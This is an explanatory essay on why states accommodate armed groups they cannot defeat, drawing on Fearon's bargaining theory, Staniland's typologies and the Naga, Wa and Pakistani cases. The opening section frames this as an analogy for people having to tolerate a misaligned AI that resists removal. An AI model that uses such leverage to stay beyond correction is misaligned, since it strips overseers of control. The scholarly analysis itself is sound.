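# When states tolerate armed groups they cannot defeat, and whether an AI could be tolerated in the same way

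## What does it mean to accommodate an armed group, and why would a state do it?

A state accommodates an armed group when it accepts, openly or tacitly, that the group will continue to exist and keep its means of coercion. In exchange, the state usually gets restraint, meaning limits on whom the group attacks, where, how visibly or how often. Governments have reached such arrangements with insurgents, drug cartels, street gangs, mafias and militias, sometimes in writing but more often through habits that neither side admits to. People might have to consider a similar arrangement with a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, if removing it became too difficult or damaging. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyzes that possibility using the same theory of war and bargaining that political scientists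 apply to states.

### The monopoly of force and its gaps

The usual starting point is the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a given territory. The word "legitimate" matters because Weber recognised that people other than soldiers and police use force, but held that they have a right to do so only as far as the state permits. A licensed security guard therefore fits the definition, but a gang that the police leave alone does not, because the government has neither authorised its violence nor stopped it.

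Real states often fall short of the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which negotiates with armed groups for access to civilians, surveys its delegations about these groups every year. *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025), which reports the latest results, estimates that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest, 74 million of them under a group's full control. The 204 million total is up 30 million since 2021, according to the ICRC's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025). Of more than 380 groups, 92 fully controlled some territory and 138 contested territory, and 81 percent of these had done so for at least four years. Most groups also govern to some extent, with 85 percent providing services, imposing security or collecting taxes.

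These are working estimates, and Bamber-Zryd warns against reading them as a comprehensive academic study. The number of groups fell from over 450 the year before largely because the ICRC changed its methods and had less capacity. The survey also includes groups that states have not accommodated, such as one that has held a valley for four years under bombardment. It therefore measures how often states fail to keep a monopoly on force, but not how often they have accepted that failure.

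Estimates of how many people live under armed groups are larger when they include criminal groups. The Brazilian Igarapé Institute's *From Narco Cartels to Criminal Networks* (2026) cites research in which roughly 14 percent of respondents across 18 Latin American countries, corresponding to about 80 million people, reported that local criminal groups provide order or reduce crime. The ICRC's figure for the whole of the Americas is 35 million, but it counts people in areas where groups of humanitarian concern hold or contest ground. The Latin American research relies on what residents report about their own neighbourhoods, where a gang can keep order without fighting the army for control.

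### Where accommodation begins and ends

Accommodation differs from a peace settlement that disarms the group, though the two can look similar. The settlement may give former fighters an amnesty, land or seats in parliament, but it takes away their means of coercion, so they cannot quickly return to war. Both sides know that an accommodated group could still resume fighting at short notice.

Accommodation requires the state to keep holding back and the group to keep restraining itself, and either may stop at any time. This distinguishes it from a one-time concession, such as freeing prisoners to recover hostages, which may be large but is finished once the exchange has taken place.

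A state that covertly sponsors an armed group arms or pays it because it finds the group useful against a neighbour or a domestic rival, whereas a state that accommodates a group would rather it were gone. A fair test is whether the government would accept the group's disappearance if it could have it without any effort or sacrifice.

In practice the test can be hard to apply. Brookings' *Local Orders in an Age of International Disorder*, a book chapter on armed groups that govern, describes poor districts in Brazil and Argentina where criminal organisations rule, often with the "acquiescence or complicity" of state actors. Acquiescence is accommodation, but complicity may just be corruption, as when a police commander profits from a gang that his government wants gone. The same chapter describes weak states that work with warlords and militias against insurgents, where toleration is hard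 to distinguish from sponsorship. The political scientist Paul Staniland calls the full range of these relations, from total war to alliance, "armed orders".

### The price of winning

When a state is said to accommodate an armed group because it cannot defeat it, this nearly always means that defeating the group would take more than the state is willing to commit. An essay on gang rule in LASA Forum, the magazine of the Latin American Studies Association, describes gang-run neighbourhoods where residents vote, pay utility bills and use public clinics. State forces can typically enter when they like, though not always without violence. They rarely stay long, and when they leave everyone still knows that the gang is in charge. These states have not been willing to keep enough police there, month after month, to replace what the gang does.

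The Brookings chapter argues that elites choose not to govern the poorest areas because doing so would mean losing lives and spending money for little material reward. The upper and middle classes often tacitly support this choice. The argument is about neglect in general, but the same reasoning applies to a decision to spare a particular group.

A simple calculation sets out the choice. Let *t* be the yearly cost of tolerating the group: its extortion, its killings, the authority the government loses. Let *c* be the cost of a campaign to destroy it, *p* the chance that the campaign succeeds, and *h* the yearly harm from a group that has survived the campaign and no longer holds back. Governments also care less about distant years than about near ones. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that next year's costs carry today. A cost of *t* in every year for ever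 then adds up to *t* + *dt* + *d*²*t* and so on, which comes to *t*/(1 − *d*). The state does better to tolerate the group when

*t*/(1 − *d*) < *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*/(1 − *d*)

The left side is what the state loses by living with the group indefinitely. The right side is what it would lose by fighting the campaign, plus the probability that the campaign fails multiplied by the losses from failure.

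In an invented example, *t* = 2, *c* = 10, *p* = 0.3, *h* = 6 and *d* = 0.9. The state's expected loss is 2/0.1, or 20, if it tolerates the group and 10 + 0.7 × 6/0.1, or 52, if it fights. The campaign itself accounts for only 10 of that 52, and the other 42 comes from the chance of losing. With the other values fixed, fighting becomes the better choice only once *p* passes about 0.83, so a government with a four-in-five chance of destroying the group should still leave it alone.

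Much of this comes from *h*. If a failed campaign left the group no more harmful than before, so that *h* were 2, fighting would cost 24 and the threshold would drop to 0.5. A group therefore gains from a reputation for doing great harm when attacked. It also gains from doing little harm when left alone, because at the original odds of 0.3, the state should fight once toleration costs it more than 5.2 a year. The group's bargaining power comes from the difference between *h* and *t*.

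A government that looks no further than the next election will tolerate an armed group that a more far-sighted one would attack. If the discount factor falls to 0.8, meaning that the government gives less weight to the future, toleration costs 10, the same as the campaign. The government then gains nothing by fighting, even if it is certain to win.

The calculation treats the state as a single actor, but the people who bear *t* are often the residents of a poor district, while the people who decide on *c* live elsewhere. If the deciders count only part of what the residents suffer, they will tolerate more than a full count would justify. The calculation also holds every quantity fixed. According to the Brookings account, an armed group that feels secure in its territory invests in governing it. Residents come to expect its rule and see it as legitimate, which makes it easier for the group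 to get taxes, recruits and intelligence. A year of toleration may therefore raise the cost of a later campaign and lower its chance of success, and a state choosing between fighting now and tolerating the group for ever should take this into account.

### Why fighting needs explaining

The armed group also makes choices, and can offer more or less restraint depending on what the state offers in return. The standard treatment of this kind of bargaining is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). He began from the observation that war is wasteful. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and keeping what the fighting destroyed.

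His example has two parties dividing $100. Either can fight instead of bargaining, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight. More generally, suppose one side would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost that side a share *a* of the stake and the other side a share *b*. Both sides then prefer a deal to fighting if it gives the first side a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This interval is called the bargaining range, and it widens as the costs of fighting rise.

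On this view, a live-and-let-live arrangement between a government and a cartel is roughly what we should expect, and fighting between them is what needs explaining. Fearon was writing about states, which have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. Inside a country, the government is normally that authority. But in a quarrel with an armed group it is also one of the parties, and no higher authority can make it keep its word, so the argument applies with little change.

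In Fearon's example, sharing the money costs nothing, but tolerating an armed group always has costs. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* include such "costs of peace" among the reasons why rational actors fight. Suppose each party in the example had to spend $25 on guards to keep the peace, and a fight would remove the need for them. Only $50 would be left to share, which is less than the $60 the two could expect between them from fighting, so no split would satisfy both.

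Where a bargaining range exists, Fearon found two main reasons why rational parties might still fail to reach a deal. One is that they have private information and an incentive to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if he attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not convince the Russians by talking, because they had no reason to believe a boast and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

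An armed group has the same difficulty with *h*. Every group wants the government to think that a crackdown will end in carnage, so the government learns nothing from the threat alone. To be believed, the group has to do something a weaker group would not dare, such as setting off a bomb in the capital, and that may start the war it was meant to prevent.

The other reason is the commitment problem. A bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather that both lived than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings might keep traders honest, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who is betrayed is dead and cannot retaliate.

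The problem also arises when strength is shifting. A side that is growing stronger can promise to keep its demands small, but once it is strong it will have every reason to ask for more. Fearon showed that the declining side does better to attack at once when *dp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *d*)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, *c* is what war costs the declining side, and *d* is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. The yearly value of everything in dispute counts as 1. With *d* at 0.9, a rise in the rival's chances from 50 to 60 percent justifies an attack that costs up to four years' worth of the entire stake. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and this can happen even if neither side is mistaken or expects an invasion. Sometimes the rising side can save the bargain by giving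 up part of its new strength, if it has a reliable way of doing so.

This helps explain why a group may turn down a generous offer to disarm. Giving up its weapons shifts power to the state, which then has much less reason to keep its promises. Accommodation avoids this problem by letting the group keep its weapons, but the state then runs the risk that the group will use the calm to grow.

Fearon allowed for a further cause, stakes that cannot be divided, but gave it less weight because parties can usually make side payments or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) treated indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, since a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result.

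### What to ask of each case

The theory leaves three questions to ask about any particular group. One is what the group wants. A government can let a gang sell drugs undisturbed and still govern, but it would cease to govern if it gave an insurgent army the capital. Political scientists therefore distinguish wars of conquest from wars of constraint, in which a side fights only to change the other's behaviour.

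Another question is whether the state can observe the group's restraint. Murders are easier to count than extortion payments, but a fall in murders may mean that the group is keeping its word or that it has learned to hide the bodies. If a bomb goes off, the government has to judge whether the leadership ordered it, a faction disobeyed the leadership, or a rival set it off to end the truce.

The last factor is whether the balance of power is shifting, and toward whom. If a group is recruiting, rearming or bribing officials faster than the state can rebuild its police, the government has a reason to strike early, even if the group has behaved well so far. When the state is gaining strength, the group cannot be sure how long being useful and peaceful will protect it.

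## What arrangements do states and armed groups make while both stay armed?

A government and an armed group can avoid open war by dividing the land between them, or by patrolling the same roads without shooting at each other. Sometimes they fight a common enemy together. Staniland (2012), in *States, Insurgents, and Wartime Political Orders*, classified relations between states and armed groups by who controls territory and how far the two sides cooperate. Control is segmented when each side holds its own areas, and fragmented when both are present in the same places. Cooperation is active when the sides work together and passive when they only refrain from attacking each other. The combinations give six "wartime political orders", including two with no cooperation.

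| | Segmented control | Fragmented control |
|---|---|---|
| Active cooperation | Shared sovereignty | Collusion |
| Passive cooperation | Spheres of influence | Tacit coexistence |
| No cooperation | Clashing monopolies | Guerrilla disorder |

Under shared sovereignty, the two sides rule separate areas and help each other. In 2007, for example, the Pakistani army helped Maulvi Nazir, a Taliban commander in South Waziristan, drive out Uzbek militants, and then left him as the main power in the area. Collusion is active cooperation in places where both sides are present. In *When Governments and Rebels Collude*, Staniland (2013) discussed Indian politicians who relied on Maoist insurgents for votes and protection, while the Maoists wanted money and protection from repression.

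Spheres of influence arise when the two sides hold separate areas and merely leave each other alone. This happened in Sri Lanka after the 2002 ceasefire, when the Tamil Tigers ran their own courts and police in the areas they held. In tacit coexistence, the two sides' forces live in the same area, as Indian soldiers and Naga rebels do in Ukhrul, a hill district in north-east India.

Before and after that ceasefire, Sri Lanka was a case of clashing monopolies, in which each side rules its own territory and fights across a front line. In guerrilla disorder, insurgents and soldiers hunt each other through the same towns and villages, as they did in Kashmir in the early 1990s.

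Most accommodation falls in the two passive orders, because active cooperation is often closer to sponsorship.

### From wartime orders to armed orders

Staniland later simplified the scheme to three "armed orders" in *Armed Politics and the Study of Intrastate Conflict* (2017): alliance, limited cooperation and military hostilities. An order ends when the group collapses or when the state incorporates the group, usually by bringing it into ordinary politics or the state's own forces. His 2021 book, *Ordering Violence*, has four orders because it divides hostilities into total war and containment.

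Waterman and Worrall, in *Order, ordering processes, and the paths of civil wars*, define order as predictable behaviour under an agreed set of rules, which may be unwritten, so the term can cover a relation that includes shooting. They compare order to queuing in an English pub, where customers follow and enforce rules that no authority has set.

Researchers code an order by tracking how one state treats one group over time. *The Politics of Pakistani Strategy on the North West Frontier* (Staniland, Mir and Lalwani 2015) lists the signs of each type of order. Sanctuary or a supply of weapons points to an alliance. Ceasefires, joint offensives and peace deals that leave the group armed point to limited cooperation. Sporadic military operations indicate low-level hostilities, roughly what Staniland later called containment, and sustained operations indicate intense hostilities. If a peace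 deal demobilises the group, the state is trying to incorporate it.

They applied this to 20 groups in north-west Pakistan, each with more than 200 fighters. Between 2002 and 2013 the state made at least 24 peace deals with 9 of them and launched at least 57 large operations against 13, so some groups got both. Relations with some groups also changed over time, which a single label per group would have hidden. The Pakistani Taliban had the most deals and the most operations, because a run of deals gave way to a growing run of offensives. The army first attacked another group, Ansar-ul-Islam, and later cooperated with it against a rival.

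Staniland and colleagues warn that their figures are substantial undercounts, partly because the army does not release information on its campaigns. A tacit bargain that neither side admits to leaves even less evidence than an offensive, so this kind of coding probably misses such bargains more often than it misses fighting.

### Six decades in Nagaland

The 2017 article's longest series covers five Naga armed groups over six decades. The Nagas are a cluster of hill peoples on the border between India and Myanmar, and the Naga National Council began a guerrilla war for independence in the mid-1950s. *Counterinsurgents' use of force and "armed orders" in Naga Northeast India* (Waterman 2020) builds on Staniland's coding and reports that the early decades and the 1980s were coded largely as hostilities. In the 1980s, a breakaway group, the National Socialist Council of Nagaland (NSCN), rejected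 an accord that members of the older council had signed in 1975. The NSCN itself split in 1988. The government agreed ceasefires with the Isak-Muivah faction (NSCN-IM) in 1997 and the Khaplang faction (NSCN-K) in 2001, and from then on the coding is limited cooperation.

The ceasefire with NSCN-IM has not disarmed the group, but full-scale war has not resumed. An essay from CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, describes Nagaland as a zone of limited cooperation that sometimes breaks down into violence but can last a long time. It contrasts this with nearby Mizoram, where a peace deal in the 1980s demobilised the rebels and brought them into politics.

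The 2017 scheme's labels are coarse enough to class two very different periods in Waterman's history as hostilities. In the campaign that began in 1956, the army burned and relocated villages, sent a whole division against one rebel position and, in 1960, called in air strikes. In the 1980s the NSCN was stepping up its attacks, but the government was dealing with crises in Punjab, Kashmir, Assam and Sri Lanka and did not pursue the group very intensively. The 2021 distinction between total war and containment would separate these periods, which matters here because a group can survive containment for decades.

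### The Wa

Myanmar has tolerated a much larger force for longer. The United Wa State Army emerged in 1989 from a mutiny inside the Communist Party of Burma and reached a ceasefire with the military government that year. It has since run its own administration in territory on the Chinese border, and outside estimates usually put its strength at more than 20,000 soldiers. Other insurgents in Myanmar agreed to similar ceasefires. According to Brenner, a scholar of the country's conflicts, these let the groups keep their arms and govern pockets of territory, while generals, rebel leaders and Chinese businessmen jointly exploited the natural resources.

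In 2009 Myanmar's government told the ceasefire groups to become border guards under army command. The Wa leaders refused. The army attacked a smaller neighbouring force in Kokang that year but left the Wa alone, so the old arrangement continued despite the state's open attempt to replace it. Under the 2012 typology, the Wa area has segmented control, and if the government keeps its soldiers out, it has few breaches to punish. India has had more difficulty dealing with breaches in the Naga hills, where government and rebel forces mix.

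### Keeping the rules

The Naga ceasefire has written rules. The South Asia Terrorism Portal (SATP), an online archive, published the main points of the January 2001 version in *Revised Ground Rules for Cease Fire between Government of India and NSCN*. NSCN-IM had to list its camps for a monitoring group to designate. Its members could not parade in uniform or with weapons in populated areas, on highways or on public transport. Armed members had to inform the nearest army or paramilitary post before moving between camps, and conceal their weapons when passing through a village. Up to 60 people who travelled often could carry identity cards and take one armed guard each. The security forces agreed to set up no new post within two kilometres of a designated camp and to give notice before patrolling within one kilometre.

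Rules of this kind are easy to check, since any patrol can see a man with a rifle on a highway. They also make surprise encounters between armed parties less likely. Extortion was harder to regulate. NSCN-IM denied that it collected money by force, but agreed that the practice "would be prevented".

The rival faction accepted tighter terms, which SATP reproduced in *Text of Cease-fire ground rules agreed upon between the GOI and NSCN-K*. They applied only in the state of Nagaland and banned the group from acquiring more arms. Such a ban guards against a group using the ceasefire to grow stronger, but soldiers cannot check compliance from the roadside.

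Daily practice has been looser than the written terms. *Parallel Governance and Political Order in Contested Territory* (Thakur and Venugopal, 2017) draws on fieldwork from 2015 to 2017 in Ukhrul, a district of Manipur state where one Naga tribe makes up over 90 percent of the population and supplies many of NSCN-IM's members. Soldiers are supposed to arrest members who carry arms in uniform outside the camps, but they rarely do. An officer of the Assam Rifles, the paramilitary force mainly responsible for containing the group, said that he often came across its patrols and had developed a rapport with his counterpart. The group also openly taxes Naga employees, taking 2 percent of their salaries.

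The security forces still try to prevent new camps and disrupt tax collection, and the group is careful not to cross certain unwritten red lines. These limits vary from place to place. An Indian officer told Thakur and Venugopal that the army dealt with NSCN-IM quite differently in Ukhrul, where the group had no armed rivals, than in Tamenglong, where the army wanted the various groups to "stay divided".

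Waterman found that the Indian government has cared more about avoiding major clashes than about strict compliance. When soldiers want to push back, they make arrests, block the group's patrol routes or march through a contested area. He calls this using force to "modify" an order, rather than to undermine or uphold it. A few arrests can warn the group that it has gone too far without ending the ceasefire, and soldiers can use a rule they usually don't enforce as grounds to act when they choose.

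Camps often cause trouble. In a standoff reported by Scroll.in, the Assam Rifles called an unauthorised camp a "gross violation" of the ground rules and said the group's leaders would be responsible for any escalation. *NSCN (IM) vacates camp, AR stay back for 'medical camp'*, in The Morung Express, describes another standoff, in which local Naga organisations held a peace rally and the group left. The defence ministry's press office said NSCN-IM had orchestrated the rally, while the organisers said they wanted both sides to keep to the ceasefire.

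Signals like these can go wrong, especially outside Nagaland. In 2001 New Delhi agreed to a ceasefire "without territorial limits", then backed down when neighbouring Indian states objected. The ceasefire rules therefore do not formally apply to NSCN-IM in Manipur and Arunachal Pradesh, where officials only "take note of" its camps. Several armed groups operate there, and a patrol that meets armed men in the forest may not know whether they belong to a group with a ceasefire. Waterman notes that soldiers who are unsure may fire first. Clashes outside Nagaland killed four NSCN-IM members and two soldiers in 2018. Senior figures on both sides have often had to arrange for their forces to pull back after such incidents.

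NSCN-K abandoned its ceasefire with India in 2015, and in June militants led by the group killed 18 soldiers. In response, the Indian army reportedly crossed into Myanmar within days, struck two camps and killed 20 insurgents. The targets were fairly minor and the operation was supposedly secret, but officials publicised it widely. Waterman reads this as force used to uphold an order and to warn every other group that still had a ceasefire. A later offshoot of NSCN-K does have a ceasefire, which it and India's interior ministry renewed for a year in April 2025. The *Ceasefire extension Agreement* (2025) made the renewal subject to the ground rules.

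When a state and an armed group stop fighting each other, other people can still face violence. Kolås (2011), in *Naga Militancy and Violent Politics in the Shadow of Ceasefire*, found that weak monitoring of the ceasefire ground rules made it easier for militants to compete for territory and illegal taxes, and that the ceasefires allowed more fighting between factions. A government that counts only its own soldiers' deaths would miss this violence.

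### Criminal groups, and an objection

Gangs, cartels and mafias seldom want to replace the state or secede from it. Nicholas Barnes, a political scientist, proposed a parallel typology for them in *Criminal Politics* (2017), running from competition to collaboration. In confrontation, the group fights the state openly. In enforcement-evasion, the police pursue the group, which mostly tries to avoid them. In an alliance, the two sides informally exchange benefits. For example, officials go easy on a group that pays them or keeps violence down. In integration, criminals work inside the state apparatus or officials take part in the criminal business, so the two organisations are hard to tell apart.

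Staniland and Barnes use "alliance" slightly differently. A gang that bribes the police and limits its shootings could be in an alliance under Barnes's scheme, but would better fit Staniland's category of limited cooperation. Barnes's enforcement-evasion is close to Staniland's containment. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell enforcement-evasion from an alliance, since a gang may be quiet because it is hiding or because it has made a deal.

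Critics complain that typologies describe without explaining, and that is partly true here. If a researcher codes a case as "hostilities" because the army is attacking, the label cannot explain the attack. Researchers can also disagree about which label fits. Thakur and Venugopal call the Naga ceasefire tacit coexistence, because the two forces share the same ground, while Staniland had classed it as spheres of influence. They may differ partly because Thakur and Venugopal looked closely at one district, while Staniland was classifying the conflict as a whole. But if the right label depends on how closely a researcher looks, so will the result of any test of a theory that uses these labels.

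The types are still useful as a measure of what a theory has to explain. Fatality counts alone could not distinguish a ceasefire from a lull, or a group the state protects from one it has not yet attacked. Explaining the differences takes evidence from outside the coding. For Pakistan, Staniland and colleagues predict the army's policy toward a group from how well the group's aims fit the army's ideology and how useful the group is to the army, then compare the predictions with the actual policy. They report that some of their predictions were wrong.

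## Which armed groups do states tolerate, and which do they fight?

Some governments crush tiny militant groups while tolerating much stronger ones for decades. Putz asked Staniland about this in *Paul Staniland*, an interview for The Diplomat, when *Ordering Violence* came out. Small groups are easier to destroy, which explains part of the puzzle, but strength is a poor guide to which groups a state will fight. India has kept a ceasefire with the strongest Naga faction since 1997, and it has also left much smaller groups in place in nearby Manipur and Meghalaya. In Kashmir and Punjab, it fought strong insurgencies intensely and offered them far less.

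Staniland argues that rulers judge an armed group's demands against their own idea of the nation, including who belongs to it, who ranks first and which demands are legitimate. He calls this idea the regime's ideological project. Insight Turkey's review of *Ordering Violence* lists the project's three parts: how inclusive the nation is, what place religion has in politics, and how far the state should redistribute wealth. A group is aligned if its demands fit the project and opposed if they contradict it. Between the two is a grey zone of groups that rulers dislike but could live with.

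How a government treats groups within each ideological class also depends on whether they are useful to it. It may need their help against a common enemy, in a violent election or across a border.

In the calculation from the first section, both judgements affect *t*, the yearly cost of toleration. A government that regards a group's existence as an attack on the nation could put a much higher value on *t* than another government with an equally strong army facing the same group. A group's usefulness to the government lowers *t*, and if *t* falls below zero, the government has become a sponsor.

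### Six roles

In *Militias, Ideology, and the State*, Staniland (2015) sorted armed groups into six roles by their ideological fit with the government and their usefulness to it, and matched each role to the strategy he expected the government to follow. One of these strategies, "collusion", ranges from holding back the police to supplying guns, so it covers both limited cooperation and alliance.

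| | Useful to the government | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Armed ally: deep collusion | Superfluous supporter: incorporation |
| Grey zone | Business partner: collusion | Undesirable: containment |
| Opposed | Strange bedfellow: thin collusion | Mortal enemy: suppression |

The Islamist militants who helped the Pakistani army against Bengalis in East Pakistan in 1971 were armed allies. An ally that has served its purpose becomes a superfluous supporter, and the government brings it into the state. In Kashmir, for example, militias that had fought insurgents on India's behalf disavowed any political agenda of their own, and the government later took them into the police.

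In Staniland's terms, NSCN-IM, the main Naga faction, is a business partner. He argues that it became willing to accept Indian sovereignty and can keep Naga areas stable, so the government tolerates its recruiting and extortion. The smaller groups in Manipur and Meghalaya are undesirables. Security forces raid and watch them but do not commit enough personnel to eliminate them. Staniland considers this the least predictable role, because a government may at times try to destroy or incorporate an undesirable group, though either takes more resources than containing it.

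States do not tolerate mortal enemies, even weak ones. Staniland's example from India is a faction of the separatist United Liberation Front of Asom that refused even to talk to the government.

"Strange bedfellows" should be rare, since a government has to be desperate to work with a group it regards as an enemy. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, parts of India's Congress party used Sikh religious militants in Punjab to try to divide a regional rival, the Akali Dal. The plan backfired, according to a review in Open Magazine, and the preacher at its centre quickly became an enemy. The case fits the prediction that such partnerships are short-lived, but it doesn't fit the claim that they require desperation, since a troublesome regional party is hardly an emergency.

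### Counting armed orders

The *Introduction* (2021) to *Ordering Violence* argues that the ideological threats governments perceive drive their responses to armed groups. To examine this claim, Staniland built a dataset covering India, Pakistan, Burma/Myanmar and Sri Lanka over nearly seven decades from independence. Each observation pairs one armed group with one central government for one year and records the armed order between them. He chose countries with a shared history of British rule, which makes them easier to compare. All four have also faced armed groups with demands about language, religion or redistribution.

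In a 2022 talk at CASI, Staniland said he collected the data mainly to learn how often each order occurs. Containment and limited cooperation were the most common, though total war and alliance also occurred often.

The data also show changes over time. In Myanmar, conflict rose in the 1960s and 1970s under the dictator Ne Win, who made deals with almost no armed groups. Ceasefires spread after he lost power in 1988, and most broke down after the 2021 coup.

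As part of his evidence on ideology, Staniland compares Islamist and other armed groups in Pakistan. The state cooperated more with the Islamists, and the difference was especially clear in alliances. He expected this, but the comparison does not control for the groups' strength, so it cannot show how much ideology matters relative to strength. He told Putz that strength and foreign backing matter too.

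He also said the book's message about its numbers was "Don't take this too seriously, but maybe take it a little bit seriously." One problem is that India's central government often gets involved only after violence has escalated. Rougher figures for a few Indian states suggest that state governments have more cooperative relations with armed groups, many of them linked to parties that need armed support at elections. A dataset of central governments will therefore miss some local toleration.

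### Pakistan's choices

Staniland compares India and Pakistan because they inherited similar institutions from Britain. He finds that groups India would treat as mortal enemies have been partners or allies in Pakistan, and vice versa. Pakistan's founders wanted a homeland for South Asia's Muslims. Its rulers have generally found Islamist demands acceptable, while movements based on language or region seemed to threaten the Muslim nation from within. India's first leaders wanted a secular state after a partition along religious lines. They came to accept bargaining over language and tribe but saw religious separatism as the great danger.

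Pakistan's army cooperated closely with Lashkar-e-Taiba, which fights in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the Haqqani network, which fought in Afghanistan. Both groups professed obedience to the Pakistani state and extended its reach abroad. The state treated separatists in Balochistan, in the south-west, much more harshly. Staniland (2020), in *Political Violence in South Asia*, describes extrajudicial killings, disappearances and a heavy military presence there, although the insurgency did not then pose a severe threat to the state. Fear of ethnic separatism explains this treatment better than the rebels' strength does.

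The Muttahida Qaumi Movement (MQM) was an exception among ethnic groups. It was an armed party of Karachi's Muhajirs, mostly Urdu-speaking families that came from India at partition, and it had votes and a resilient organisation. The state tried to suppress it between 1992 and 1996, and the army sponsored a splinter group against it. By the early 2000s the MQM was the military ruler Pervez Musharraf's main partner in the city, and in 2003 the army dropped the splinter group. The security forces cracked down on the MQM again in 2013. It remained a Muhajir party throughout, so its usefulness to the state explains these changes better than its identity does.

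The Pakistani Taliban (TTP) are harder to explain. The army launched escalating offensives against them between 2009 and 2014. It had also made a deal with Hafiz Gul Bahadur, whose Islamist faction in North Waziristan helped keep the area stable and was largely left alone in return. Staniland argues that some Islamists became enemies because they came to offer a radically different vision of the state. But before 2009 Pakistani governments had sought ceasefires with factions that later became central to the TTP, and they looked for an understanding with the group in 2013 and announced another ceasefire in November 2021. The TTP's ideology is unlikely to have changed that often. Most of this history fits a simpler rule, that the army attacked groups when they fought it and made deals with them when they seemed ready to stop.

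That rule works less well in India, where Naga and Kashmiri insurgents both fought the state for years. Like Staniland, Waterman contrasts Kashmir, where the government cracked down relentlessly and left little room for negotiation, with the Northeast, where it felt less threatened and reached a variety of arrangements with armed groups.

### Judging what a government believes

The TTP case points to a measurement problem. A group's ideological class, like the labels for armed orders, explains nothing if the researcher infers it from how the army treats the group. Staniland tries to avoid this circularity by looking at what political movements wanted before they came to power. For example, the Congress party's hostility to religious separatism was already clear in its leaders' letters and speeches.

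This works for broad categories, such as religious or linguistic movements, but helps less with classifying a particular group. Staniland treats the Punjab militants as strange bedfellows, meaning that they opposed the government's project while Congress was using them. The Open Magazine reviewer describes their leader as first "aligned" and later an "enemy". Two informed readers can disagree about this even after the event, so a researcher who already knows how the government treated a group will find it hard to judge the group's ideology independently.

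E-International Relations' *Review* objects that the book often treats each government or armed group as a single actor. In north-eastern Nigeria, total war with Boko Haram in one district might exist alongside limited cooperation in another, with local politicians and army officers pursuing their own aims. The reviewer also found the case studies thinly sourced, with little testimony from people who took part in the conflicts. Staniland restricts the theory to fairly coherent governments of medium to strong capacity. He also accepts that ideology matters less in an extreme emergency. For example, almost any government in Cambodia in 1975 would have recognised the Khmer Rouge as the enemy, because they were about to take the capital.

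### State strength and borders

A well-known rival explanation is state weakness. James Fearon and David Laitin argued in 2003 that civil wars break out mainly where governments are poor and weak and rough terrain shelters rebels, rather than where ethnic or religious divisions are deepest. Their theory is about where insurgencies start, but extended to toleration, it suggests that states live with the groups they cannot reach.

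This may well account for the Wa, but capacity alone cannot explain why a government treats two groups differently at the same time. Nor can terrain explain why the TTP and Gul Bahadur's faction were treated differently, since both operated in the mountains of the north-west. India kept its ceasefire with NSCN-IM even as the state grew stronger and violence declined. According to Staniland, its interior ministry's spending rose by an average of 15 percent a year between 2011–12 and 2020–21, and reported conflict deaths in the Northeast fell from about 1,100 in 2008 to fewer than 100 in 2018. Capacity limits what a government can do, but even a strong government has to decide which groups are worth the effort of fighting.

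Kashmir and Punjab both border Pakistan, which suggests another reason for India's severity there. In *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?*, Butt (2017) argues that external security explains the difference. A province's secession suddenly shifts the international balance of power, which creates a commitment problem.

In India, the effect of location is hard to separate from that of ideology. The religious insurgencies that Delhi fought hardest were on the Pakistani border, while the Maoists, whom it mostly contained, were deep in the interior. Staniland accepts that both location and ideology shaped policy towards the Maoists. The Northeast is also a border region, but China's support for insurgents there had fallen sharply by the time of the Naga ceasefires. At the CASI talk, a questioner suggested looking for a religious insurgency far from any border. If the state treated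 such a group harshly, that would support Staniland's explanation, while leniency would support Butt's.

### Fighting the first to deter the rest

Walter argued in *Building Reputation* (2006) that governments also think about groups that have not yet rebelled. If one minority wins autonomy, others may conclude that the government is weak and demand the same. A government with many potential challengers may therefore fight the first of them even if a concession would be better for it in that one case. The idea comes from economics, where a firm may accept losses in a price war to keep competitors out of its market. Fighting deters later challengers only if they can see what happened and are unsure how tough the government is. In *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to the country's other minorities.

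Walter's 2006 test used data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. She scored each movement by the most it ever obtained: 0 for nothing, 1 for reforms such as language rights, 2 for territorial autonomy and 3 for independence. The scores measure political concessions, so a movement could score 0 even if the state left its fighters alone, or 2 while the army was still hunting them. She used the number of ethnic groups in a country to estimate how many challengers the state might face in the future. She controlled for the value of the disputed land, the two sides' capabilities, democracy and the length of the conflict.

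Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, reproduced her main model, which covers 86 movements in 51 countries. Each additional ethnic group lowers the model's underlying score for concessions by 0.10 (standard error 0.05). Ten additional groups would therefore lower it by one standard deviation of the variation the model leaves unexplained, which is a substantial difference. Concessions were also less likely where land that might later be disputed had more strategic value.

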